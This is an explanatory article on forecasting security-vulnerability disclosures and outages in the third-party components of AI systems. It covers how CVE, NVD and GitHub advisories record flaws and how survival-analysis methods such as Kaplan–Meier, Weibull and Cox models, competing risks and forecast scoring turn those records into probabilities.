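# Forecasting vulnerability disclosures and failures in the third-party components of AI systems

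## AI system components and how their vulnerabilities are recorded

Vulnerability forecasting estimates how many security flaws will be disclosed in a body of software over a future period, or how soon the next one will be. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, for example to read private data or crash a service. Engineers had already used the same statistical methods to model when machines break down, and medical researchers had used them to model how long patients survive. Security researchers have applied them mostly to operating systems, browsers and ordinary code libraries, and AI systems are a newer application. Developers build AI systems largely from parts that other people wrote and maintain, so they inherit the flaws in those parts and must wait for others to fix them. The parts can also fail without an attacker, as when a provider's service goes down or a volunteer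 stops maintaining a library.

### Components and dependencies

These components differ considerably in what they do. NumPy is a numerical library that does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, and much of the AI software written in Python uses it. vLLM is a serving engine, a program that loads a language model onto graphics processors and answers requests from many users at once. Because it accepts requests over a network, an outsider may be able to reach a flaw in how it reads them. LangChain is an agent framework, which connects a model to tools such as a search engine or a database, so the model's output can trigger actions.

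A downloaded model file is harder to classify. One of Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, is a set of files that anyone can download from Hugging Face, and it consists almost entirely of numbers. But some model file formats, such as Python's pickle, can also contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens the file. A hosted model service, such as OpenAI's API, takes text over the internet and returns text. The customer never receives the software, cannot inspect it and usually has little control over when it changes.

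Components use other components. If a program's own source code calls a library, that library is a direct dependency of the program, and whatever the library calls in turn is a transitive dependency. All of them together form the dependency tree. A much simplified one for a customer-support assistant might look like this:

```
support assistant
├── LangChain
│   └── Pydantic
├── vLLM
│   ├── PyTorch
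│   ├── NumPy
│   └── Transformers
│       └── NumPy
├── Qwen model file
└── OpenAI API
```

The team that built the assistant chose LangChain and vLLM but probably never made a decision about NumPy, which came in as a dependency of both vLLM and Transformers, a library for loading and running models. *Forecasting the risk of software choices* (Budde, Paramitha and Massacci, 2024) defines each node of the tree as one version of a library, since a flaw often affects some versions and not others. Branches can also meet, so the two NumPy entries above count as one component if they are the same version. The paper's definitions cover only libraries, so including a model file and a hosted service in the tree stretches them somewhat. The hosted service also has its own tree of components, which the customer cannot see.

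A flaw in NumPy can expose the assistant even if the assistant's own code is faultless. Budde and colleagues call this propagation. Whether the flaw does harm depends on whether an attacker can reach the faulty function through the assistant's inputs. Checking every route is a lot of work in real AI systems, whose dependency trees are many times larger than this one.

### The life of a vulnerability

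Someone introduces a flaw into the code. Someone else may find it and report it to the maintainers, who write a fix, and a public notice appears. An attacker may exploit the flaw at any stage, possibly before anyone else has noticed it. Authors use different terms for these events and differ on what "disclosure" means. *Time Lag-Based Modelling for Software Vulnerability Exploitation Process* (Anand, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme by Andy Ozment in which the "disclosure date" is the day the finder tells the vendor and the "public date" is the day everyone else learns of the flaw. Most recent work uses "disclosure" for the first public record of a vulnerability, usually an advisory or a catalogue entry, and the word has that meaning from here on.

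Outsiders can recover few of the dates. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, looked for a dated, machine-readable record of each event for 3,758 vulnerabilities with some evidence of exploitation.

| Event | What an outsider can usually see | Share with a date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduced | Release date of the earliest affected version, as a stand-in | not available |
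| Found | Very little | 9.6% |
| Reported to the maintainers | Nothing, unless the report was itself public | 0% |
| Disclosed | The advisory or catalogue entry | 98.1% |
| Fixed | The new release; less often a dated security record | 15.7% |
| Exploited | A sighting, or the day a catalogue listed it | 99.9%, because the sample required it |

The figure for finding makes the record look better than it is, because all but one of the 362 dates came from Red Hat, a Linux distributor. They give the day Red Hat learned of the flaw, which may be long after the finder did. A model fitted to public records therefore models disclosure, even where its title uses the word "discovery".

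Lidestri and Rowe (2022), in *Quantifying the Milestones of Cyber Vulnerabilities*, used the proxy from the table for the date of introduction. They could estimate this date for 7,893 of the operating-system vulnerabilities they studied from 2018 to 2021. The median time from introduction to disclosure was 1,364 days, and the middle half ranged from 708 to 2,371 days. These times are probably overestimates, because Budde and colleagues note that it is common practice to treat all earlier versions as vulnerable when a vulnerability is disclosed. Where nobody has tested the older versions, this practice moves the estimated date of introduction earlier.

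The five in six exploited flaws without a dated fix are not necessarily still open, because Bonhomme and Dulaunoy accepted only structured evidence, such as a vendor's advisory with a dated remedy, and the original release of an open-source library seldom comes with such evidence. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) used code repositories instead in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*. Of 832 vulnerabilities in Maven, the main package collection for Java, they could date every step for 593. In 82% of those cases, the repaired version was already out when the entry appeared in the US government's vulnerability database. In the other 106 cases, users knew of the flaw but had no repaired version to move to, sometimes for more than four months.

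An earlier study, *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), found much the same order, with the fix coming first in 86% of its cases. In one case, the maintainers of Apache James, a mail server, put the repaired version into Maven on 19 October 2017, announced it on a mailing list at 23:14 that night, and had the release on GitHub by six the next morning. So disclosure often comes at the end of a repair, and the maintainers have some choice over its date. All this evidence comes from ordinary software, and maintainers of AI packages may time their fixes and disclosures differently.

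Hasan and colleagues also found that 43% of the 832 fixes were silent, meaning that the code change was visible but nothing in or around it mentioned a vulnerability. For most of the remaining fixes, a public bug report described the problem before the government database listed it. The first public record of these vulnerabilities is therefore older than the date in a dataset built on that database, so a forecaster has to choose one type of date and use it consistently.

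Exploitation dates warrant the most caution. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's sample, 2,401 of the 3,756 dates are only the day a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities added the entry. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added 287 on the day its catalogue opened. Attackers can also be exploiting a vulnerability that has no public record. A telemetry study by Bilge and Dumitraş, which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

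### CVE, GitHub and the NVD

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier, such as CVE-2021-39139. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may assign identifiers within an agreed scope, write most of the entries. Many CNAs are suppliers covering their own products, but open-source foundations, security researchers, national response teams and bug-bounty companies can be CNAs too. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported more than 530 CNAs in August 2026. One of them, the code-hosting company GitHub, had by then published over 7,000 identifiers that year.

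Suppose a researcher finds that a specially written request makes vLLM run the sender's code. She reports it privately to the maintainers through GitHub. They draft an advisory and ask GitHub, as CNA, for a CVE identifier. The CVE entry is then "reserved", meaning the number exists but the details are secret. The maintainers release a fixed version and disclose the vulnerability by publishing the advisory. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require the CNA to publish the full CVE record within 72 hours of disclosure and recommend doing so within 24.

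The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs, then takes in published CVE records but not reserved ones (NVD, *Vulnerability Status*). NVD staff can enrich an entry by adding a severity score, a type of weakness and a machine-readable list of affected products. Since April 2026, NIST has done this only for entries that meet its priority criteria (NIST, 2026).

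GitHub maintains its own database of advisories for open-source packages, each with an identifier that begins with GHSA. Its curators check the vLLM advisory and link it to the right package and version range, and GitHub's Dependabot tool can then alert projects that use an affected version. If a different CNA had published the flaw, GitHub would have automatically copied the entry from the NVD and marked it "unreviewed", and unreviewed advisories don't trigger alerts. Not every GitHub advisory has a CVE identifier, so counts of GitHub advisories and CVEs are not interchangeable.

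Several CNA rules determine what a count of CVE entries measures. Products that share the same vulnerable code share a single identifier, so the flaw in vLLM gets one entry, under vLLM, and the owner of the support assistant would not find it by searching for the assistant's name. CNAs should also give each separate flaw its own identifier, but some have been combining several flaws in one record. In September 2026 the CVE Board (2026), which governs the programme, began work on making separate identifiers mandatory. A stricter rule would raise the count even if the software did not change.

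Hosted services leave fewer public vulnerability records. A CNA must not reject a vulnerability solely because the product is a cloud service or an AI system, but the rules encourage disclosure only where a flaw could do significant harm or where someone other than the supplier has to act or reassess a risk. A provider that repairs a flaw on its own servers may conclude that neither condition applies. OpenAI (2025) assigns identifiers for its own products under a policy that covers vulnerabilities discovered outside its standard internal security processes, which excludes flaws that its staff find in the ordinary course of work. A hosted service may therefore have few CVE entries because it has few flaws, or because its provider has a good internal team and no obligation to publish.

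The practice for model files is still unsettled. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* is NVIDIA's case for assigning CVEs to the software that uses models instead of to the models. NVIDIA publishes both frameworks and models, so it has an interest on both sides. A working group on AI similarly told the CVE Board that most issues arise in the applications of models, not in the models themselves, and it drafted a playbook on when problems such as unsafe file loading should receive an identifier. On this view, if a model file runs hostile code when a program opens it, the flaw is in the program.

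### Forecasting a disclosure and detecting a flaw

A code scanner looks for flaws in the current software, and a dependency scanner compares the versions in a dependency tree with existing advisories. A disclosure forecast instead estimates the probability that a vulnerability will be made public within some future window, and it can be good even though nobody yet knows where the flaw is. Budde and colleagues conclude that the data behind a forecast must therefore exclude anything people learned about the vulnerability during that window.

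They apply the distinction to EPSS, a well-known scoring system, which they call reactionary. That is a little harsh, because EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. However, it scores only vulnerabilities that already have a published entry.

Better detection does not increase disclosures at a fixed rate, because people still have to check each finding and write the record. According to Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, Mozilla credited Anthropic's Mythos model with finding 271 vulnerabilities in a single release, but only 24 of the 100 largest CNAs had sped up their publishing over 18 months.

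### Three questions and the decisions behind them

Security teams need to estimate how many disclosures to expect in a given period so they can assign enough people to read the entries that might matter. In February 2026 FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecast 50,000 new CVE entries for the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). By 18 September more than 67,000 had been published and the website CVEForecast.org projected 96,000 for the year, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the total had passed that projection with six weeks of the year left. A team that reads one entry in fifty and relied on FIRST's forecast would have expected to read 1,000 entries in the year, but would have had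 over 2,000 to read by mid-November.

Someone choosing between two libraries, or deciding whether to update one this month, needs to know how soon a vulnerability in a given component is likely to be disclosed, and a yearly total doesn't show that. Budde and colleagues give an example from August 2021, when the developers of Jira, a popular bug tracker, put out two releases that both used version 1.4.17 of XStream, a library that converts data to and from XML. CVE-2021-39139 was then disclosed, a severe flaw affecting every version of XStream except the newly released 1.4.18. Updating to 1.4.18 would have avoided the flaw, but the developers had no reason to think it was urgent. They had no estimate of the probability that a vulnerability affecting 1.4.17 would be disclosed within, say, the next 90 days, which they could have weighed against the work of updating. Budde and colleagues later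 computed such an estimate and it favoured a quick update, but a single example chosen with hindsight is weak evidence for a method.

Another forecasting question is how long it will be until a component fails in some other way. A hosted model can go offline temporarily, or its provider can withdraw it for good. Maintainers abandon libraries, and attackers sometimes insert malicious code into a legitimate release. Forecasts of these failures can help an organization decide what fallback to arrange, such as a contract with a second provider or a local copy of a model file and the staff to run it. CVE data cover little of this. Under the CVE Program rules, the end of support for a product is not in itself a vulnerability, and neither is general-purpose malicious code, though a CNA may assign an identifier when someone has tampered with a legitimate product. Forecasters therefore have to use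 other records, such as providers' incident histories, release dates and repository activity.

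## How time-to-event models turn records into forecasts

A team deciding whether to update a library needs to know the probability that a vulnerability in it will be disclosed within, say, the next 90 days. Public records contain only the dates of past disclosures and a much longer list of components that have never had one. Survival analysis, also called time-to-event analysis, turns these records into probabilities. Here the event is the first disclosure of a vulnerability in a package, unless otherwise noted. A "clean" package is one with no disclosure so far, even if it contains undisclosed flaws.

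An analyst has to define the event and decide when the clock starts, as *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) recommends. Starting the clock at a package's first release will give different answers from starting it at the release of the version in use. The starting date may also be unreliable. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) measured how long flaws in the Linux kernel lasted, counting from the code change that introduced each one. Many of the flaws trace back to a single change of 16 April 2005, when Linus Torvalds moved the kernel into the version-tracking system Git without its earlier history, so any flaw written before that date is older than the records show.

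### Survival and hazard

The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. If S(12 months) is 0.70, about 70% of such packages should reach a year after release without the event.

The hazard λ(t) is the rate at which the event happens at time t among packages that have not had it yet. A hazard of 0.02 per month means that about 20 of every 1,000 packages with no disclosure so far will have their first in the coming month.

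Each function determines the other. Over a very short interval du, a clean package stays clean with probability 1 − λ(u)du, which is almost exactly exp(−λ(u)du). To be clean at time t it must get through every such interval, so the probabilities multiply and the exponents add:

S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du

H(t) is the cumulative hazard.

A forecaster usually knows that a package has lasted until time t and wants the chance of an event in the next h days. Of all packages released, a share S(t) are clean at time t and a share S(t+h) are still clean at the end of the window. The difference is the share whose event falls inside the window. Dividing it by the share that reached time t gives the forecast:

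P(event within h days, given none by t) = [S(t) − S(t+h)] / S(t) = 1 − S(t+h)/S(t)

If a package has had no event by time t, the probability that it has one within the next h is 1 − exp(−[H(t+h) − H(t)]), where H is the cumulative hazard, so the forecast depends only on the hazard between t and t+h. Two years without an event should lower the forecast only if the hazard falls with age or if the lack of events suggests that this package is safer than others.

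### Ten packages over two years

Here is a made-up example. A team follows ten packages for 24 months from their first release.

| Packages | What happened | Months observed, each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | First disclosure | 3 |
| B and C | First disclosure | 7 |
| D | Maintainer withdrew the package | 10 |
| E | First disclosure | 15 |
| F to J | Still clean when the study ended | 24 |

The team knows that D went at least 10 months without a disclosure and F to J at least 24, but not when their first disclosures would have come. This is called right-censoring, or just censoring, and it affects most records in vulnerability data.

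The Kaplan–Meier estimator includes censored packages for as long as the team observed them. For each month with a disclosure, it calculates the share of packages still at risk that had no disclosure that month, then multiplies these shares together.

| Month | Packages at risk | Disclosures | Share staying clean | S(t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 0.70 |
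| 15 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.58 |

Package D is in the at-risk group at months 3 and 7 but has left it by month 15. Software researchers use this method widely. For instance, *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities in the npm and RubyGems* (2021) applied it to 2,786 vulnerabilities in the main package collections for JavaScript and Ruby.

For a package with no disclosure by month 12, the curve gives a 1 − 0.583/0.70 = 17% chance of one in the next six months. For a package with no disclosure by month 16, it gives zero, because none of the ten packages had a disclosure between months 16 and 22. The curve also stops at month 24, so it gives no forecasts beyond that. With so few events, Kaplan–Meier describes the records well but is a poor way to make quarterly forecasts.

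Assuming a constant hazard gives a smoother forecast. The estimated hazard is then the number of events divided by the exposure time, which is the total time the packages were at risk and under observation. The exposure time here is 3 + 7 + 7 + 10 + 15 + (5 × 24) = 162 package-months, so the rate is 4/162, or about 0.025 per month. The chance of a first disclosure in the next quarter is 1 − exp(−3 × 0.0247), or about 7%, whatever the package's age.

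Dropping the six censored packages because they "have no date" keeps all four events but only 32 package-months. This raises the rate to 0.125 per month and the quarterly forecast to 31%, more than four times the correct figure. The error is smaller when fewer records are censored. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) simulated 1,000 patients with about 31% censoring and a true median time of 25. Kaplan–Meier estimated the median at 25.1, while dropping the censored patients gave 22.1.

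Even the 7% is a rough figure. NIST's engineering handbook *Assessing Product Reliability* explains that precision depends on the number of failures rather than the number of units tested, so five failures among ten units provide more information than two among a thousand. With four disclosures, a 95% confidence interval for the quarterly probability runs from about 2% to 17%. Following more packages that never have a disclosure would lower the estimate but would not make it much more precise relative to its size, so forecasters often pool the records of similar components.

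Both calculations also assume that censoring is uninformative, meaning that packages that drop out of view were as likely to have a disclosure as those that remain. Package D might violate this assumption, for example if its maintainer withdrew it after a private report of a serious flaw. The team can bound the resulting error by calculating S(24) for the two extreme cases. It is 0.50 if D would have had a disclosure straight after its withdrawal and 0.60 if D would have had none throughout, so uncertainty about one package in ten can change the two-year estimate by ten percentage points.

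### Hazards that rise or fall with age

The Weibull model lets the hazard change with age, using one extra parameter:

S(t) = exp(−(t/η)ᵏ)

The scale η stretches the curve along the time axis. The shape k determines whether the hazard falls with age (k below 1), stays constant (k equal to 1), or rises (k above 1). The table uses three fixed values of k, with η chosen to best fit the ten packages.

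| Shape k | Chance of a disclosure in the first 3 months | Chance in months 25–27, if clean until then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 16% | 3% |
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 1% | 17% |

So the choice of shape can matter more than anything else in the forecast. Estimating the shape from the data as well gives a best fit of 0.99, almost exactly a constant hazard, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.4. Ten packages are too few to show whether old packages are safer than new ones.

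Engineers often have physical reasons to expect the hazard to have a particular shape. Many machines follow what NIST calls a bathtub curve, in which the failure rate starts high, stays flat for a long time and then rises as materials wear out. Code doesn't wear out, but its hazard might still rise because more people use and examine a package, or because the maintainers keep adding code. It might fall if researchers have already found the flaws that are easy to find.

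Large datasets do not always show which curve fits best either. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) studied how long Java packages in the Maven collection kept a vulnerable dependency. It rejected the constant-hazard and Weibull models with a goodness-of-fit test and preferred a gamma distribution, another flexible curve. Yet the Weibull scores better than the gamma on the Akaike information criterion, a second measure of fit that the paper reports. The 3.4 million package versions in the study also trace back to only 2,676 vulnerabilities, so the observations are far from independent and the goodness-of-fit test may overstate the evidence. The event in that study is a repair, and disclosure times may follow a different curve.

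### Comparing components with Cox regression

Packages differ, and a forecaster may want to know whether popularity, size or release habits go with a higher hazard. Cox regression, the most common method for this in medicine, multiplies a shared baseline hazard by a factor that depends on the package's features:

λ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The analyst can estimate the coefficients b without assuming a shape for the baseline λ₀(t). If x₁ is 1 for packages with some feature and 0 for the rest, exp(b₁) is the hazard ratio between the two groups.

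*Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* (Robinson, Koulecar and colleagues, 2022) fitted such a model to 2,066 popular projects, 62% of which were censored. The event was abandonment, defined as the last recorded change to the code. Projects that did not publish major releases had a hazard ratio of nearly 3, meaning that among projects still active at a given age, those without major releases were being abandoned at nearly three times the rate of the others. This is an association, so it gives no reason to expect that relabeling a minor release as a major one would keep a project active longer.

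*Survival Analysis Part II* (Bradburn, Clark and colleagues, 2003) gives a group's survival probability as the baseline survival probability raised to the power of the hazard ratio. A hazard ratio of 3 therefore doesn't triple the probability of disclosure, though it comes close over short periods. If the ten packages above are the baseline, a group with a hazard ratio of 3 has a quarterly disclosure probability of 1 − 0.929³ = 20%, close to three times the baseline 7%. Over 24 months, its probability is 1 − 0.583³ = 80%, less than twice the baseline 42%.

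The model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the ratio between two groups' hazards is the same at every age. The assumption fails if, for example, a company's new packages get intense scrutiny for six months and ordinary attention afterwards. It failed in the Python data, where some of the survival curves crossed. Robinson and colleagues replicated an earlier study on the same dataset and obtained a hazard ratio of 19.3 for projects with few developers, compared with 5.95 in the original. They attribute part of this gap to the failed assumption and suspect that differences in data retrieval and software also contributed. In both studies, projects with few developers tended to be abandoned earlier, but the estimates of the effect differ too much to use in a forecast.

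Accelerated failure time models are an alternative in which a feature stretches or shrinks the time to the event by a constant factor. This is easier to explain to a manager than a ratio of hazards. In a lung cancer trial that Bradburn and colleagues analysed, adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy roughly doubled the predicted median time to relapse, from 8 months to 16. *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* (2026) used both kinds of model to study how long individual lines of source code last, and found effects that an ordinary regression on lifespan had missed.

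### Packages first observed at a later age

Many records begin well after a component's release. A security team may start tracking a package that is already three years old, or an advisory database may start covering a programming language long after its main libraries appeared. Statisticians call this late entry, or left truncation. If the team takes on only packages with no disclosure or failure before tracking begins, its data will omit the packages that had one earlier.

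Suppose the team in the example adds an eleventh package that is clean at 12 months old and stays clean until 24 months. It should count as at risk only from month 12. There are then seven packages at risk in month 15 instead of six, and S(24) is 0.70 × 6/7 = 0.60. If the team counts it from its release, it also enters the calculations for months 3 and 7, and S(24) is 0.62. The package had no chance of appearing in the data as a failure in those months, so counting those months makes packages look safer than they are. In the constant-rate model, the package adds 12 package-months of exposure, not 24.

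One package that enters observation late adds little error to the estimate, but the error grows quickly as more do. In a simulation by Alligon and colleagues, 42% of patients had their event before observation began and so never appeared in the data. The true median was 25. Ignoring late entry gave an estimate of 31, while adjusting the set of patients at risk gave 24.4.

The same mistake can distort comparisons. Alligon and colleagues cite a study in which actors who won an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than their less successful peers. The winners had to live long enough to win, and a reanalysis that accounted for this found no significant difference. Likewise, packages that had a professional security audit before their first disclosure will look safer partly because each had to go without a disclosure until its audit. To avoid this bias, an analyst can count the months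 before each audit as unaudited time.

### Repeated disclosures

A widely used package can have dozens of disclosures, and a team that runs it cares about later ones as well as the first. NIST uses "hazard" only for first failures and "rate of occurrence" for repeated failures of a repairable system. The estimate is again the number of events divided by exposure time, but a package now stays at risk after each event. If disclosures arrive independently at a constant monthly rate r, their number over h months follows a Poisson distribution with mean rh, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−rh).

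Suppose the team keeps watching packages A, B, C and E until month 24 and records five more disclosures in them. The extra observation adds 64 package-months, bringing the total to nine disclosures in 226 package-months. The average rate of 0.040 per month gives a package an 11% chance of a disclosure in the next quarter. But packages had 0.025 disclosures per month before their first disclosure and 0.078 after it, so the average is too high for a package with no past disclosures and much too low for one that has already had a disclosure.

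The Andersen–Gill model, the most common extension of Cox regression to repeated events, rules this pattern out because it assumes the risk is the same whether or not earlier events have occurred. *A systematic comparison of recurrent event models for application to composite endpoints* calls this a very strong assumption. *Comparison of statistical methods for the analysis of recurrent adverse events* recommends modelling event counts when events are frequent and don't affect one another. It recommends modelling the time between events when they are infrequent and the aim is to predict the next one.

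Two things could explain the higher rate after a first disclosure. Some packages may contain more flaws than others. If the first disclosure merely reveals which ones, the forecast should rise and stay high. Or a disclosure may attract researchers who look for similar flaws nearby, and the forecast should then fall again as they move on. The dates alone seldom distinguish between these explanations, especially when one audit produces several disclosures on the same day.

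Rates can also change with age. A simple way to model this is to split time into intervals and estimate a separate constant rate for each. In simulated data from Alligon and colleagues, the overall rate was 0.139 events per person-year, but it rose from 0.015 in the first ten years to 0.471 in the sixth decade. More intervals track such changes more closely but leave fewer events in each, so a forecaster working with vulnerability data can rarely use more than a few.

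### Competing events

So far, package D has counted as censored. That is right if people still run copies of it and researchers could still publish flaws in it, because the team has only stopped tracking it. If D's withdrawal rules out any later disclosure, the withdrawal is a competing event, meaning one that prevents the event of interest. Treating D as censored would then mean assuming that a disclosure will still happen.

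The appropriate quantity is the cumulative incidence, the probability that a disclosure has occurred by time t when withdrawal could have come first. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, calculate it in two steps. They first find the share of subjects free of both events just before each date, then multiply it by the fraction of those at risk who have the event of interest on that date, and add up the results. For the ten packages:

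| Month | Share free of both events just before | Fraction with a disclosure | Added to cumulative incidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1/10 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 2/9 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The withdrawal in month 10 lowers the share from 0.70 to 0.60 before month 15. After two years, 40% of packages have had a disclosure, 10% have left without one and 50% remain clean and available. One minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate gives 42% for disclosures. The error is small here, but it grows with the number of departures. In data that Alligon and colleagues cite on stem cell transplant patients, treating death as censoring gave a five-year relapse probability of 0.515, and treating it as a competing event gave 0.316.

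NIST nevertheless tells engineers to treat failures from other causes as censored when they study one cause of failure. This is a sound way to estimate how soon a part would fail from corrosion if nothing else could break it, provided that the causes are independent. A company that has promised to keep running its own copy of a library after the maintainers leave might want that estimate, but one that would replace the library as soon as its maintainers withdrew it should use the cumulative incidence.

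### Scoring a forecast

One package's outcome in one quarter is not enough to judge a 7% forecast of a disclosure, because a disclosure would not refute the forecast and a quarter without one would barely support it. Forecasters therefore score many forecasts together.

For yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 7% forecast of a disclosure in a given quarter scores 0.0049 if none occurs and 0.8649 if one does. Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe.

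When the forecast is a whole distribution, such as the number of disclosures next quarter, the usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, y is the actual outcome, and the bracketed term is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. In effect, the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. For ten new packages with a 7% chance each, the forecast probability is 0.48 that none has a first disclosure, 0.84 that at most one does and 0.97 that at most two do. If two packages have a disclosure, the score is 0.48² + 0.84² + 0.03², or about 0.94. A prediction of exactly one would have scored 1, because the CRPS of a single number is its absolute error.

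Forecasts are calibrated if events given probability p happen in about a fraction p of cases. Checking calibration takes a lot of data when events are rare. For example, if 100 independent forecasts of 7% are perfectly calibrated, anywhere from 2 to 12 disclosures would be unsurprising.

Scores mean little without a baseline. Suppose a model rates 50 of 100 packages as lower-risk and the other 50 as higher-risk. In the next quarter, two of the lower-risk packages and five of the higher-risk ones have a disclosure.

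| Forecast | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group | Disclosures expected | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always zero | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.0700 |
| Same rate for all | 7% | 7% | 7 | 0.0651 |
| Model 1 | 4% | 10% | 7 | 0.0642 |
| Model 2 | 12% | 30% | 21 | 0.0874 |

Forecasting zero for every package is correct for 93 packages in 100 but useless for planning. Model 1 has exactly the right probability for each group, yet its Brier score is little more than 1% better than that of the single shared rate. Such small improvements are normal for rare events, and a low Brier score reported without a baseline may be weak evidence that a model forecasts well.

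Model 2 ranks the packages exactly as Model 1 does but scores worse than either baseline, and a team that relied on it would plan for three times too many disclosures. Many papers on survival models report mainly the concordance index, or C-index, which measures only ranking. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the subject with the higher predicted risk had the event sooner, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) gives an example in which a model orders five of six pairs correctly, for a C-index of 83%. When censoring hides which event in one pair came first, that pair is dropped and the score becomes four out of five. Multiplying all the predicted probabilities by three leaves the C-index unchanged, because their order stays the same.

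*Position* (2025), whose subtitle includes the phrase "stop chasing the C-index", made this case with synthetic data. *The C-index illusion* (2026) then tested three published models from outside medicine. One failed a calibration test, a problem its C-index could not have revealed, though the test used the same data the model was fitted to. Absolute errors also grew at longer horizons, but a comparison with a baseline didn't show the models getting relatively worse, so the distant future may be harder for any method to predict. Three models are too few to show how common these problems are, but the arithmetic behind Model 2 holds for any model.

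Ranking can also be weak when group medians are far apart. In the newest of six Linux kernel branches that Przymus and colleagues compared, the median flaw lasted 1,112 days before a fix, against 2,677 days in the oldest. But lifetimes varied so much within each branch that the rank association between branch and time to fix was only 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to a C-index of about 0.57. Choosing the branch with the lowest median would shorten the wait for a fix on average, but many flaws in that branch would still outlast flaws in the others.

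### Backtesting

A model nearly always looks accurate on the records used to fit it, so a backtest is a fairer test. The forecaster picks a past date, fits the model using only the information available then, forecasts the following period and scores the result, then moves the date forward and repeats.

At month 12 of the example, the team would have seen three disclosures in 99 package-months, because E's came later. The rate would have been 0.030 per month, and the quarterly forecast would have been 9% instead of 7%. For the six packages still under observation, the model would have predicted 1.8 first disclosures over the next 12 months, and one occurred. The forecast was reasonably close, but a single trial with one event is almost no evidence that the model works. Using the rate of 0.025 from the full 24 months would have tested the forecast against data that had helped to produce it.

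Filtering a real catalogue by date isn't enough to reconstruct what it contained on that date. Przymus and colleagues warn that dates in CVE records are unreliable because CNAs sometimes assign identifiers retroactively. An entry dated March may therefore have been added later, and its list of affected versions may have grown since. Archived copies of the database avoid this problem where they exist. The list of packages must also date from the time of the forecast. A backtest on today's most popular AI libraries leaves out those that people have since abandoned, and the forecaster would not have known which libraries would become popular.

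A model that passes every backtest can still forecast badly when the recording process changes. On 13 February 2024, the Linux kernel project became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) and began to issue roughly ten times as many CVE identifiers for the kernel as various organisations had previously reported. A model backtested on the kernel's disclosure dates up to January 2024 could not have predicted that increase from those dates.

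## Forecasting the total number of published vulnerabilities

A forecaster can count disclosures, either in one product over its lifetime or across the whole CVE catalogue, and project the count forward, instead of modelling the time until an event in each of many packages. The catalogue gains tens of thousands of entries a year, so chance matters much less than it did with ten packages. Changes in how vulnerabilities are recorded, like the Linux kernel project's in 2024, still matter just as much.

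### Curves for a single product

A vulnerability discovery model is a formula for Ω(t), the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in one product by time t after its release. An analyst fits the formula to the disclosures so far and extends the curve to forecast future totals.

Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya proposed the best-known of these models in 2005. They assumed that a product ships with a fixed stock of B vulnerabilities that people will eventually find. The rate of finding then depends on how many flaws remain and on how much attention the product gets, with the count so far standing in for attention:

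dΩ/dt = AΩ(B − Ω)

The constant A sets the speed. Solving the equation gives a logistic curve,

Ω(t) = B / (1 + BC·exp(−ABt))

where C depends on the count at the start. The curve climbs slowly at first, is steepest when half the stock is public, and flattens as it nears B.

Forecasters most want to know the stock B, but early records provide almost no information about it. For example, two hypothetical products could each start with two disclosures and have AB = 0.1 per month, even though one contains 100 flaws and the other 400.

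| Months after release | Disclosed, stock of 100 | Disclosed, stock of 400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | 7 |
| 24 | 18 | 21 |
| 60 | 89 | 268 |

While Ω is small next to B, both curves grow almost exponentially at the rate AB, so any B will fit if A changes to keep AB the same. The two products become easy to tell apart only when the smaller stock starts to run low.

A fixed stock of flaws is also an odd assumption when each new release of vLLM adds code that may contain more. Analysts can fit a separate curve to each release, but releases share code, so one flaw then counts in several curves. Even for unchanged code, researchers dispute whether searching depletes the stock.

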